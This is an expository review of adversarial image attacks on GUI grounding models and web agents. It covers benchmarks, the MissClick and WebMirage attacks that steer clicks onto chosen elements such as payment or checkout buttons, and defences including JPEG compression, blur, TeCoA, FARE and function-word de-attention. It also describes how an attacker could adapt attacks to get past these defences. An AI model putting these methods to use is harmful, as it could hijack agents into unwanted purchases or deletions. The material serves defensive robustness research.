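Programs that operate a computer by looking at its screen rely on a form of visual grounding called GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. The program gives a model a screenshot and an instruction, and the model returns the point to click. An attacker can alter a screenshot just as he can alter a photograph, but here a wrong answer may cause the program to submit a payment or delete a file. Answers are also scored differently than in other visual grounding tasks.

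### When a click counts as correct

A prediction is correct if the click falls inside the annotated box of the right element. When a model returns a box instead of a point, *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a 2025 benchmark of professional software, takes the centre of that box as the click, as do other tests.

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an invoice with two buttons, "Review details" and "Pay now". Suppose the screenshot is 1,280 by 720 pixels. "Review details" runs from 600 to 720 across and 400 to 430 down, an area of 3,600 pixels. "Pay now" is the same size and to its right, from 740 to 860 across. The instruction is to review the details.

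One model returns a loose box around the correct button, from 570 to 750 across and 390 to 440 down (9,000 pixels). Its IoU is 3,600/9,000 = 0.40, so it would fail the 0.5 rule used for photographs, but the click is correct because the box and the button have the same centre. Another model returns a box of the right size, 50 pixels too far right. Its IoU is 2,100/5,100 = 0.41, which would also fail, but the click lands 10 pixels inside the button's right edge. If the box were 70 pixels too far right, it would fail under both rules.

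For a model that returns boxes, the click rule is never stricter than the IoU rule. If the centre of the box lies beyond one edge of the element, at least half of the box does too, so the overlap is at most half the box and the IoU cannot exceed 0.5. An untargeted attack therefore has to move the same box further to succeed under the click rule.

The distance is still short, because screen elements are small. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) measured 896 elements and found a median area of 0.39% of the screen on web pages, 0.73% on desktops and 1.40% on mobile devices. The "Review details" button also covers 0.39% of its screen, whereas the man in the red cap covers about 20% of his photograph. A click at the centre of the button misses if it moves more than 60 pixels horizontally or 15 pixels vertically.

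Both main attack studies use ScreenSpot-v2. The original ScreenSpot, from *SeeClick* (2024), contains over 600 screenshots from mobile, desktop and web interfaces and separates text targets from icons and other widgets. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) corrected its wrong bounding boxes and ambiguous instructions to produce ScreenSpot-v2, which has 1,272 tasks (501 mobile, 334 desktop and 437 web).

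The two models tested in both studies are OS-Atlas-Base-7B, which returns boxes, and UGround-V1-7B, which returns points. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) lists OS-Atlas-7B at 85.1% on the benchmark and UGround at 87.7%. The strongest open models now score 93% to 96%, according to *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

### Noise, low resolution and a first attack

Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, first tested ordinary disturbances by adding noise and blur to screenshots and changing their colours and contrast. They left out changes of lighting and perspective, which affect photographs but not screenshots. The largest drop in accuracy was 5.27%, for OS-Atlas under blur.

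Low resolution reduced accuracy far more. Limiting images to about 200,000 pixels (256 × 784) lowered the average from 82.3% to 44.9% for OS-Atlas and from 86.8% to 70.2% for UGround. At that limit, the "Review details" button would shrink from 120 by 30 pixels to about 56 by 14.

Newer models also lose accuracy when the screen or the instruction changes in ordinary ways. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested three models of the same size, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points when the browser zoom was set to 70%, and by 27 to 56 points when the instruction described the target by its position ("the button above 'Email'") instead of its name.

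For their untargeted attack, Zhao and colleagues used PGD to move the image embedding away from the original, as Gao and colleagues had done with MiniGPT-v2. Both attacks used 100 steps and a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of clean accuracy lost. The next table shows the accuracy under attack calculated from this rate, in per cent, at full resolution. The last row weights the six groups equally.

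| Target | OS-Atlas: clean | Under attack | UGround: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile, text | 94.1 | 60.0 | 96.2 | 74.5 |
| Mobile, icon or widget | 73.0 | 29.4 | 83.9 | 46.9 |
| Desktop, text | 92.8 | 34.5 | 94.9 | 51.5 |
| Desktop, icon or widget | 66.4 | 17.1 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| Web, text | 89.3 | 41.9 | 91.9 | 65.0 |
| Web, icon or widget | 78.3 | 25.1 | 78.3 | 46.8 |
| Mean | 82.3 | 34.7 | 86.8 | 51.7 |

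On every platform, both models lost a larger share of their accuracy on icons than on text. Text on mobile screens held up best, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to simpler interfaces.

They also conclude that low resolution makes the attack much more effective. This is clear for UGround, whose relative loss rose from 41% to 71%, but for OS-Atlas the loss rose only from 59% to 63%. At low resolution, the attack left OS-Atlas with about 18% accuracy and UGround with 21%. SeeClick, an older model tested only at low resolution, fell from 52% to 13%.

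The targeted attack aimed at a box in the top left corner covering 0.04% of the image, a hundredth of the area of the corner box that Gao and colleagues used. At full resolution it succeeded in 0.43% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.85% on UGround. At low resolution it succeeded in 3.66% of cases on OS-Atlas, 23.30% on UGround and 76.33% on SeeClick. Zhao and colleagues suggest that OS-Atlas may be hard to steer because the attacker has to make it produce a whole box instead of a point. The 0.43% rate alone does not show that it is impossible to make OS-Atlas click on a chosen spot.

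### Why the position of a digit matters

OS-Atlas and UGround output each coordinate digit by digit, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Ran and Zhao start from the fact that some of these digits affect the click much more than others. Changing the hundreds digit by one moves the coordinate by 100 units, while changing the last digit by one moves it by one unit.

The centre of "Review details" is 516 units from the left edge of the screen. If an attack makes UGround output 616 instead, the click moves 128 pixels to the right and lands on "Pay now". An output of 517 would move the click by little more than a pixel. With OS-Atlas, the click is at the midpoint of the box, so a 100-unit error in one edge moves it by only 50 units, or 64 pixels, into the gap between the two buttons.

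An attack that merely makes the correct text less probable, like the one on MiniGPT-v2, ignores this difference. MissClick's untargeted version instead estimates where the click will land. It replaces each digit with its average value under the model's own probabilities:

$$\tilde{c} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} 10^{\,m-j} \sum_{v=0}^{9} v\, p_j(v),$$

where $m$ is the number of digits and $p_j(v)$ is the probability that digit $j$ is $v$. Suppose the model gives the hundreds digit a probability of 0.8 of being 5 and 0.2 of being 9. The average is 5.8, so the estimated coordinate is 80 units higher than if the model were certain of 5. The attack alters the screenshot to push the estimated click as far as possible from the correct one.

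The average of the model's predicted digits is an unreliable target when the attacker wants a click at one particular point. In an example from Ran and Zhao, the attacker wants a 5, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.48 to 1, 0.16 to 8 and 0.36 to 9. The average is 5, but the model writes 1, the most probable digit. The targeted version of the attack therefore raises the probability of each desired digit directly. It weights the hundreds, tens and units digits of a three-digit coordinate by 100, 10 and 1, so the hundreds digit receives 90% of the total weight.

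### What a weaker attack would have shown

Ran and Zhao gave every attack full access to the weights, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. They counted only tasks that the model had solved on the clean screenshot. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click lands outside the correct box. A targeted attack succeeds if the click lands in the box of another element, picked at random from those annotated in the same screenshot. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

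| What the attack changes | OS-Atlas: untargeted | UGround: untargeted | OS-Atlas: targeted | UGround: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer text | 37.91 | 27.07 | 13.13 | 15.61 |
| Image embedding | 58.45 | 42.21 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Probability of the digits, equally weighted | 43.88 | 26.98 | 35.24 | 50.69 |
| Probability of the digits, weighted by place | 62.65 | 53.87 | **44.86** | **62.67** |
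| Estimated distance of the click | **75.07** | **72.93** | 15.73 | 27.59 |

The figures in bold are those of MissClick. Every row uses the same model, budget and number of steps, so the differences come from what the attack optimises. On UGround, the untargeted success rate ranges from 27% to 73%. As in the attack on the coordinate text of MiniGPT-v2, lowering the probability of the correct answer does less harm than disturbing the image embedding.

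The embedding attack's rates of 58.45% and 42.21% are within one percentage point of the relative losses of 59.00% and 41.32% that Zhao and colleagues measured with the same method. An easier test is therefore unlikely to explain MissClick's higher success rates.

The next table shows the untargeted results converted to percentage accuracy on all 1,272 tasks. Tasks that the model failed on the clean screenshot also count as failures under attack. "Text attack" is the attack on the probability of the whole answer.

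| Platform | OS-Atlas: clean | Text attack | MissClick | UGround: clean | Text attack | MissClick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 81.7 | 39.8 | 12.0 | 88.3 | 59.3 | 19.2 |
| Web | 82.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 85.1 | 62.0 | 17.4 |
| Mobile | 87.0 | 66.7 | 30.7 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 32.7 |
| All | 84.2 | 52.3 | 21.0 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 23.9 |

UGround keeps 64% accuracy under the text attack but only 24% under MissClick, a stronger attack with the same budget. A tester who used only the text attack would therefore have overestimated UGround's robustness. UGround is also 12 points more accurate than OS-Atlas under the text attack, but the gap under MissClick is 3 points, small enough to be chance. As with any PGD result, even the MissClick figures are upper bounds on accuracy under the strongest possible attack with that budget.

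The better objective also works with much smaller changes. On a sample of 300 tasks with a budget of 4/255, MissClick's untargeted version succeeded in 54.6% of cases on OS-Atlas and 54.3% on UGround. The targeted version reached 24.9% and 34.7% with the same budget, about twice the 13.8% and 17.2% that the targeted text attack reached at 16/255.

Both models kept the most accuracy on mobile screens, where elements are larger and a click has to move further to miss. But the targeted attack on UGround succeeded more often on mobile (66.8%) than on desktop (59.0%) or web (59.5%) screenshots.

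MissClick depends heavily on access to the model it attacks. Targeted images prepared on OS-Atlas succeeded against UGround in 3.37% of cases, and those prepared on UGround succeeded against OS-Atlas in 8.71%. The embedding attack sometimes transfers much better. Its untargeted images prepared on UGround succeeded against OS-Atlas in 54.72% of cases, almost as often as those prepared on OS-Atlas itself, but the rate from OS-Atlas to UGround was only 14.16%. Both models derive from Qwen2-VL, so these results provide little evidence about transfer to other model families.

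### Compressing or blurring the screenshot

Ran and Zhao also tried two simple defences, JPEG compression at quality 75 and a slight blur, which they applied to each screenshot before it reached the model. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Processing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | none | 84.20 | 75.07 | 44.86 |
| OS-Atlas | JPEG | 79.25 | 19.61 | 4.55 |
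| OS-Atlas | blur | 80.82 | 20.92 | 3.12 |
| UGround | none | 88.29 | 72.93 | 62.67 |
| UGround | JPEG | 87.50 | 16.83 | 3.75 |
| UGround | blur | 87.66 | 13.09 | 2.25 |

Blur and JPEG compression each stopped most of the attacks. UGround lost less than a point of clean accuracy, while OS-Atlas lost 3.4 points with blur and 5.0 with JPEG. Some of the attacks that still counted as successful may therefore be errors caused by the processing itself. With JPEG and no attack, OS-Atlas solved about 63 fewer tasks, equal to 6% of the 1,071 tasks in the untargeted test.

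These tests were not adaptive, because the attack did not account for the processing when it generated its images. Blurring is a simple calculation that an attacker can include in every PGD step, which makes the resulting changes more likely to survive it. JPEG compression involves rounding, which makes gradients less useful, but an attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. Ran and Zhao did not try either method and do not claim robustness against such an attacker. Their results show that MissClick's images are fragile, but do not establish that blurring a screenshot makes it safe.

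### From a wrong click to a wrong action

The box rule counts every miss the same, whether the click lands on an empty margin or on "Pay now". Zhang and colleagues examined where misses land for ten models on five datasets, without any attack. Between 74% and 88% of the wrong clicks hit another element, whereas only about 23% to 39% would be expected to if the clicks fell at random points outside the target.

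Attacked models may not behave in the same way. MissClick's untargeted version pushes the click as far away as it can, so the click may land on an empty part of the screen. Ran and Zhao do not report how many of these clicks hit another element. The 75.07% success rate on OS-Atlas therefore counts wrong clicks without showing how many would have any effect. The targeted rates are closer to a measure of harm, since every success lands on a different element. In one example, the attack moves a click from the quantity field to the checkout button, though many other elements would be harmless to click.

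Some clicks outside the target's box still do what the user wanted. An online shop may link a product's picture and its title to the same page, and clicking the label beside a checkbox usually ticks the box. Yuan and colleagues reviewed a sample of clicks by 11 models that were marked wrong on ScreenSpot-v2, and judged that 6.4% would have had the intended effect. The share was 14.4% on web pages and about 1% on mobile and desktop screens. Crediting these clicks would raise a model's score by 0.2 to 1.8 points, which matters when two leading models are a point apart but cannot explain a loss of 60 points under attack.

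The most direct test is to let the program carry out its action and see what happens. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with an attack called WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, most of them on public shopping and booking sites. The attacker has full access to the program and its model when preparing the image, but controls only one picture on the page, such as a product photograph, while MissClick may alter the whole screenshot, including parts that no website controls.

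WebMirage made the browser carry out the attacker's chosen action in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack judged the same way. With SeeAct, one of the programs, 90.0% of attacks succeeded at the targeted step, and 86.9% went on to complete the final choice, such as a purchase or booking. These programs choose from a list of labelled elements instead of writing coordinates, so the rates are not comparable with MissClick's. Against models from other families, the success rate fell to between 4.5% and 23.8%.

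JPEG compression at quality 75 stopped most of MissClick's attacks, but 75.2% of WebMirage's still succeeded. A defence designed against WebMirage gives the elements new random labels at every step. It cut the attack's success rate on shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut the program's accuracy without an attack from 100% to 15.9%. Accuracy started at 100% because Han and colleagues used only tasks that the program had completed correctly before the attack.

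## Three defences and how they were trained

Blurring a screenshot or relabelling its elements changes the input before it reaches the model. A defender who can retrain the model can instead make it less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, by Tian, Lin and colleagues, compares three ways of doing this on RefCOCO+. TeCoA and FARE are forms of adversarial fine-tuning, or further training on attacked images. The paper's own method, Function-word De-Attention (FDA), changes how the words of an expression attend to the image and uses no attacked images. The model is ALBEF, which uses a heatmap to choose among a detector's boxes.

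### TeCoA: keeping attacked images close to the right text

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, developed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) for CLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. It can do this for classes that had no labelled examples in training. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), ordinary adversarial training destroys this ability because it breaks the link between images and text. TeCoA therefore uses the class sentences during training.

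Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write the TeCoA loss for an image $x$ of class $y$ as

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}, \qquad f_k(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $t_k$ the sentence for class $k$. The loss is low when the image is much closer to its own sentence than to the others. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with the dog sentence and 0.20 with the cat sentence. If an attack changes these to 0.18 and 0.24, the loss rises.

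Training alternates between attack and repair. For each image, PGD looks for the altered version $z$ within the budget that has the highest loss, and the optimiser then adjusts the image encoder to lower the loss on that version:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{TeCoA}}(z, y_i).$$

Mao and colleagues report that their approach raised CLIP's robustness by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

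### FARE: keeping the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues make two objections to TeCoA. It trains against a fixed list of ImageNet classes, so it can distort the features of everything else. Its loss also compares only the directions of embeddings and ignores their lengths. If the original encoder gives an image the embedding (3, 4) and the fine-tuned one gives (6, 8), every cosine stays the same, and so does the loss. But an MLLM that reads the embedding directly now receives numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

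Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor text:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

The original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ stays frozen, and its embedding of the clean image is the target. PGD searches for the altered image whose embedding under the new encoder is furthest from that target, and training then reduces the distance. In the example above, the doubled embedding would have a loss of 3² + 4² = 25. If the loss falls to zero, the new encoder also gives every clean image its original embedding, so a developer can insert it into an existing MLLM without retraining the rest.

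Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small change in the embedding means a small change in its similarity to any text:

$$|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x), \psi(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right) \|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2.$$

If the original embedding has length 5 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.2.

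They trained FARE and TeCoA encoders on ImageNet for two epochs (full passes through the data), with ten PGD steps per image. This took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put the encoders into LLaVA-1.5 without further training. The table gives LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. This average mixes two scales but allows a comparison between encoders.

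| Vision encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE scores higher than TeCoA in every column when both have the same training budget. Doubling FARE's training budget lowers its score by about 6 points on clean images and raises it by about 6 under the stronger attack. Any comparison with these methods therefore depends on the training budget the experimenter picks.

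FARE's loss constrains one vector for the whole image, not the patch tokens that most MLLMs use. The LLaVA results show that the patch tokens still gain some protection, but not whether they retain enough spatial detail for the model to draw an accurate box.

### Why function words might matter

FDA is based on a claim about function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning of their own. A targeted attack pushes an image's features towards those of a wrong text. Tian and colleagues argue that it pushes them mainly towards words that are already close to the image. "The" suits almost any picture, so the attack can match it with a small change, whereas a picture with no cap in it has to change a great deal to match "cap".

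They tested the idea on ALBEF by removing one type of word at a time from the Flickr30k captions. Removing function words was the only change that made attacks less successful, and it also lowered clean retrieval accuracy the least. In one of their examples, the attack shifts the model's attention to the wrong person, and removing the function words shifts it back to the right one.

The argument has a gap. If "the" fits every picture, matching it does not help an attacker much, because the right and wrong texts usually both contain it. To succeed, an attack must make the wrong text fit better than the right one, so it needs words that differ between the two. Function words could still do harm by spreading attention over irrelevant regions, where altered pixels can influence the result.

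### How FDA subtracts attention

In ALBEF's fusion encoder, each text token sends out a query and each image region has a key and a value. The product of query and key gives a score for that token and region. A softmax turns a token's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of the regions' values:

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}_{\text{regions}}\left(\frac{Q(F_T)\, K(F_V)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) V(F_V).$$

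$F_T$ and $F_V$ are the features of the text and the image, and $d_k$ is the length of a key.

FDA adds a parallel calculation. It runs the text encoder again with every token masked except the function words and a summary token that ALBEF places in front of each text. The resulting features $F_{T_f}$ go through the same queries and keys:

$$S = \frac{Q(F_{T_f})\, K(F_V)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

FDA then normalises these scores with a softmax across the regions, to show which regions each token attends to, and another across the tokens, to show which token attends most to each region.

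$$D_t = \operatorname{softmax}_{\text{regions}}(S)\, V, \qquad D_v = \operatorname{softmax}_{\text{tokens}}(S)\, V.$$

Finally, it subtracts each result from the ordinary attention and keeps the smaller number at every position:

$$\hat{A} = \min\big(A - G(D_t),\; A - G(D_v)\big).$$

The gate $G$ controls how much FDA subtracts. Tian and colleagues give no formula for it.

This example uses the photograph of the two men, the expression "the man in red", and three image regions: the man in red, the other man and the street. To keep the arithmetic short, let the regions' values be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the output lists the attention weights, and let $G$ halve its input. The table gives made-up scores from the function-word calculation, already exponentiated, so a softmax only requires dividing by a sum.

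| Token | Man in red | Other man | Street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| "the" | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| "in" | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The summary token's scores across the regions add up to 10, and dividing each score by that total gives weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each score by its column's total across the tokens (5, 10 and 20) instead gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2.

Suppose an attack has changed the summary token's ordinary attention to 0.40 on the man in red, 0.45 on the other man and 0.15 on the street, so the wrong man has the largest weight. Subtracting half of the weights across the regions leaves 0.35, 0.20 and −0.05. Subtracting half of the weights across the tokens leaves 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. Taking the smaller result for each region gives 0.30, 0.20 and −0.05, so the man in red has the largest value again.

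The example works because the function words attend mostly to the wrong man. If an attack shifted their attention to the man in red, the subtraction would reduce the attention on him instead. The result also contains a negative number and no longer adds up to 1, and the equations include no step to rescale it. The later layers can adapt to such outputs during fine-tuning.

With realistic values, the minimum is harder to interpret. The equations apply it after multiplying by $V$, whose entries can be negative, and for a negative entry the minimum picks the weaker of the two corrections. But Tian and colleagues' heatmaps show attention probabilities after one and two subtractions, which suggests that the program may subtract before multiplying. The code would show which order it uses. A January 2026 notice on the paper's GitHub page, *Function-word De-Attention*, said the code would follow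 shortly, but a copy of the page from April still had none.

FDA adds no parameters. A developer fine-tunes the model on clean images as usual, with the subtraction switched on, and does not have to run PGD on every image.

### Layers, heads and word lists

Tian and colleagues evaluated their design choices by the relative fall in the success rate of targeted attacks. If 20% of attacks succeed on the undefended model and 15% on the defended one, the fall is 25%. The next table gives this fall, in per cent, for different numbers of fusion layers. TCL and BLIP are two other models with fusion encoders.

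| Layers with FDA | ALBEF, retrieval | TCL, retrieval | BLIP, retrieval | ALBEF, grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 18.48 | 13.92 | 52.51 | 71.43 |
| First two | 16.91 | 11.14 | 53.98 | 92.33 |
| All | 6.45 | 8.52 | 26.46 | 81.83 |

Subtracting only in the early layers worked better for retrieval than subtracting in all layers, on all three models. For grounding, subtracting in one layer worked worse than subtracting in all of them, and subtracting in two worked best. Tian and colleagues expected early subtraction to work better because later layers may already have absorbed the distraction, but the grounding results only partly fit that explanation.

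They state that they used the first two layers throughout, but in their main retrieval results, the clean scores for ALBEF and TCL on Flickr30k match the one-layer version, which works better for those two models. They seem to have chosen the setting using the test results, which makes FDA look somewhat better than it would on fresh data.

Each layer has twelve attention heads that work in parallel. On ALBEF retrieval, with FDA in all layers, subtracting in the first six heads reduced attack success by 6.45%, while subtracting in the last six increased it by 8.70%. Head numbers are only labels, so the first six are not "shallower", as Tian and colleagues describe them. The difference therefore comes from the trained weights, and a developer would have to repeat the test for each new model. Tian and colleagues did not compare heads on grounding.

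The choice of encoder had a larger effect. FDA can also subtract attention in the text encoder, or in both encoders. The table gives clean retrieval accuracy and the success rates of two attacks at 4/255. Masked APGD is an adaptive version of APGD that hides the function words while computing the altered image.

| Where FDA subtracts | Clean, text to image | Clean, image to text | APGD | Masked APGD | Average fall in attack success |
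|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95.9 | 85.6 | 16.0 | 79.0 | |
| Text encoder | 95.1 | 85.3 | 24.7 | 17.3 | −2.5 |
| Both | 93.8 | 85.0 | 21.9 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
| Fusion encoder | 95.6 | 85.5 | 13.7 | 73.1 | 18.5 |

Tian and colleagues chose the fusion encoder because it has the best average, but an attacker would choose the most effective attack, which changes the ranking. Masked APGD succeeds 73% of the time against the version they chose, while neither attack exceeds 22% against the version with FDA in both encoders. (Their full results give about 21.7% for masked APGD with the text encoder, instead of 17.3%, which does not affect this comparison.) That version loses about 2 points of clean accuracy in one direction of retrieval and half a point in the other. Masked APGD may be poorly suited to a model that subtracts within the text encoder, so a better adaptive attack could narrow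 the difference.

A word list of 91 function words did slightly better than one of 208 common words and symbols. It reduced attack success by 6.45%, compared with 4.22% for the longer list, and clean accuracy was also a little higher.

Several other tests bear on whether function words are the cause. When Tian and colleagues masked the function words during fine-tuning, attack success fell by only 1.56%, compared with 23.07% for FDA, although masking the words should remove any weakness they bring. Two FDA variants, one subtracting only the attention of words such as "a" and "the" and the other only the attention of adjectives, reduced attack success by 9% to 15%. Adjectives are not on the list of function words, so at least two fifths of FDA's benefit seems achievable with words that carry plenty of meaning. This suggests that subtracting some attention may help whichever words it comes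 from.

However, the benefit grew with the share of function words. Tian and colleagues also used the model to select the tokens least similar to the image. Attack success fell by 7.62% when 26% of the selected tokens were on the short list of function words, and by 12.41% when 79% were.

All the tests of word lists used retrieval captions, which are full sentences. RefCOCO+ expressions are much shorter, and many, such as "red cap", have no function words. For those expressions, according to the equations, the parallel calculation includes only the summary token, so FDA subtracts something like the model's default attention pattern. If this subtraction is what improves grounding, function words contribute little to the improvement. Scoring expressions that contain function words separately from those that don't would test this.

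The short list also contains words that can determine which object is meant, such as "no", "not", "under", "between" and "with". FDA does not delete these words from the ordinary attention, but its subtraction may still weaken their effect. A clean score on RefCOCO+ cannot show whether this happens, because the dataset has no location words and few negations. The 2026 *Ref-Adv* benchmark would be a better test because it has many negations.

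### Training and clean accuracy on RefCOCO+

For grounding, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned ALBEF with FDA for ten epochs and kept the model from the last epoch. They trained the TeCoA and FARE versions for one epoch with a budget of 1/255. They kept this training weak so that all the models would have similar clean accuracy and differ mainly in robustness. The test attacks had budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

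| Clean accuracy on RefCOCO+ | val | test A (people) | test B (other objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.5 | 65.9 | 46.3 |
| TeCoA | 57.2 | 64.7 | 45.0 |
| FARE | 56.4 | 64.2 | 44.7 |
| FDA | 58.1 | 66.8 | 46.1 |
| TeCoA with FDA | 57.0 | 64.9 | 45.3 |
| FARE with FDA | 56.1 | 63.7 | 44.7 |

TeCoA lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 to 1.3 points and FARE by 1.6 to 2.1. FDA lowered it by 0.4 points on val and 0.2 on test B, but raised it by 0.9 on test A, which is about 52 of 5,726 expressions. Tian and colleagues report a gain of 0.3% on grounding in their abstract. The average gain over test A and test B is 0.35 points, but it falls to 0.1 when val is included. FDA's differences are all small enough to be chance, so it is best described as leaving clean accuracy unchanged.

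The undefended scores match those that Zheng and colleagues and Han and colleagues reported for ALBEF, to within rounding, so all three groups may have used the same published weights. Fine-tuning ALBEF again for ten epochs without FDA, as a control, would separate the effect of the subtraction from that of a new training run.

In a zero-shot test, FDA in the first two layers lowered ALBEF's average grounding accuracy from 53.12% to 52.68%, while FDA in all layers raised it to 53.34%. These changes are also too small to mean much.

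### Whether the comparison is fair to TeCoA and FARE

It is sensible to compare defences at similar clean accuracy, because a method could otherwise appear more robust while losing most of its accuracy on unattacked inputs. In Tian and colleagues' retrieval tests, the defences were poorly matched. BLIP's clean accuracy in finding images fell from 97.2% to about 90% with TeCoA and FARE, but only to 96.5% with FDA. The defences' clean accuracies were much closer on grounding.

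According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), Mao and colleagues also used a budget of 1/255 to train TeCoA, with two PGD steps for ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues later found that ten steps, two epochs and a different optimiser worked better. FARE's published versions used 2/255 and 4/255, so the 1/255 that Tian and colleagues used was at most half its usual budget.

The amount of training differs more. Two epochs on ImageNet, which has roughly 1.3 million images, give an encoder over 2.5 million attacked examples. One epoch on RefCOCO+ gives about a twentieth as many, with about 120,000 expressions and fewer than 20,000 different photographs. Tian and colleagues explain that longer training with either method reduced clean accuracy too much. They do not report whether a lower learning rate or a mixture of clean and attacked images would have avoided this.

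The gap between ten epochs and one seems smaller when measured in computing time. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so an epoch with ten steps per image takes roughly as much computation as eleven ordinary epochs. If Tian and colleagues used ten steps, training the baselines took about as much computation as training FDA.

FDA had an advantage in tuning. Its designers tried several combinations of layers, heads and words and had the attack results for each, but they report only one version of each baseline. A fairer test would be to train TeCoA and FARE at several budgets and lengths and plot robustness against clean accuracy for all three methods. If FDA stayed ahead along the whole curve, the claim would be much stronger.

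The main comparison also favours FDA because it uses targeted attacks, whereas TeCoA and FARE train against perturbations that do damage in any direction, as in an untargeted attack. FDA cuts the success rate of the targeted attacks by over 90%, while the baselines cut it by 12% to 22%. For untargeted attacks on grounding, Tian and colleagues tested FDA only in combination with TeCoA or FARE.

Both baselines are also dated for a paper that appeared in December 2025. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* had already used PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR as baselines in July of that year. PMG-AFT adds guidance from the original model to TeCoA, and TGA-ZSR guides the model's attention. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds two more: AdvFLYP, which trains on image-text pairs from the web, and its own method, TRAG, which uses the text encoder to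 limit how far the image features drift. All four methods come from work on CLIP, so using them with a fusion encoder would require adapting them, as Tian and colleagues did with TeCoA and FARE.

None of the three defences was exposed to altered text. This omission matters for ALBEF, because replacing a single word is enough to lower its accuracy on RefCOCO+. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) criticises earlier defences for protecting only the image encoder, and proposes a training loss that includes both attacked images and attacked text.

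At nearly equal clean accuracy, FDA resisted targeted image attacks on ALBEF better than lightly trained versions of TeCoA and FARE. The comparison does not show that FDA is better than adversarial fine-tuning at full strength.

### Defences for multimodal language models

Tian and colleagues did not apply FDA to LLaVA or Qwen, though they expect the transfer to be easy. It may be harder than they expect. In these models, image and text tokens share one sequence and one softmax, with no fusion encoder where text attends to the image in a separate step. A developer would therefore first have to decide which part of the attention to subtract. ALBEF's boxes also come directly from a heatmap of the attention that FDA changes, whereas an MLLM generates its coordinates after many further layers.

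Most recent defences for MLLMs aim to protect captioning and question answering. Malik and colleagues argue that methods like FARE limit robustness by staying close to CLIP's original embedding. They dropped that restriction and retrained LLaVA around encoders other researchers had trained at web scale on attacked images and text. Under strong attacks, the retrained models beat those with swapped-in encoders by an average of 28 points on CIDEr, a captioning score, and by 11.7% in question answering.

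Malik and colleagues also trained the whole MLLM on attacked images. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this made the model worse on both clean and attacked images. With a robust encoder, it added 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in question answering. Their main tests cover captions, answers and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce forbidden content, but developers of grounding models may also need to make the vision encoder robust first. That would fit the finding that disturbing MiniGPT-v2's image embedding did more harm than attacking its coordinate text.

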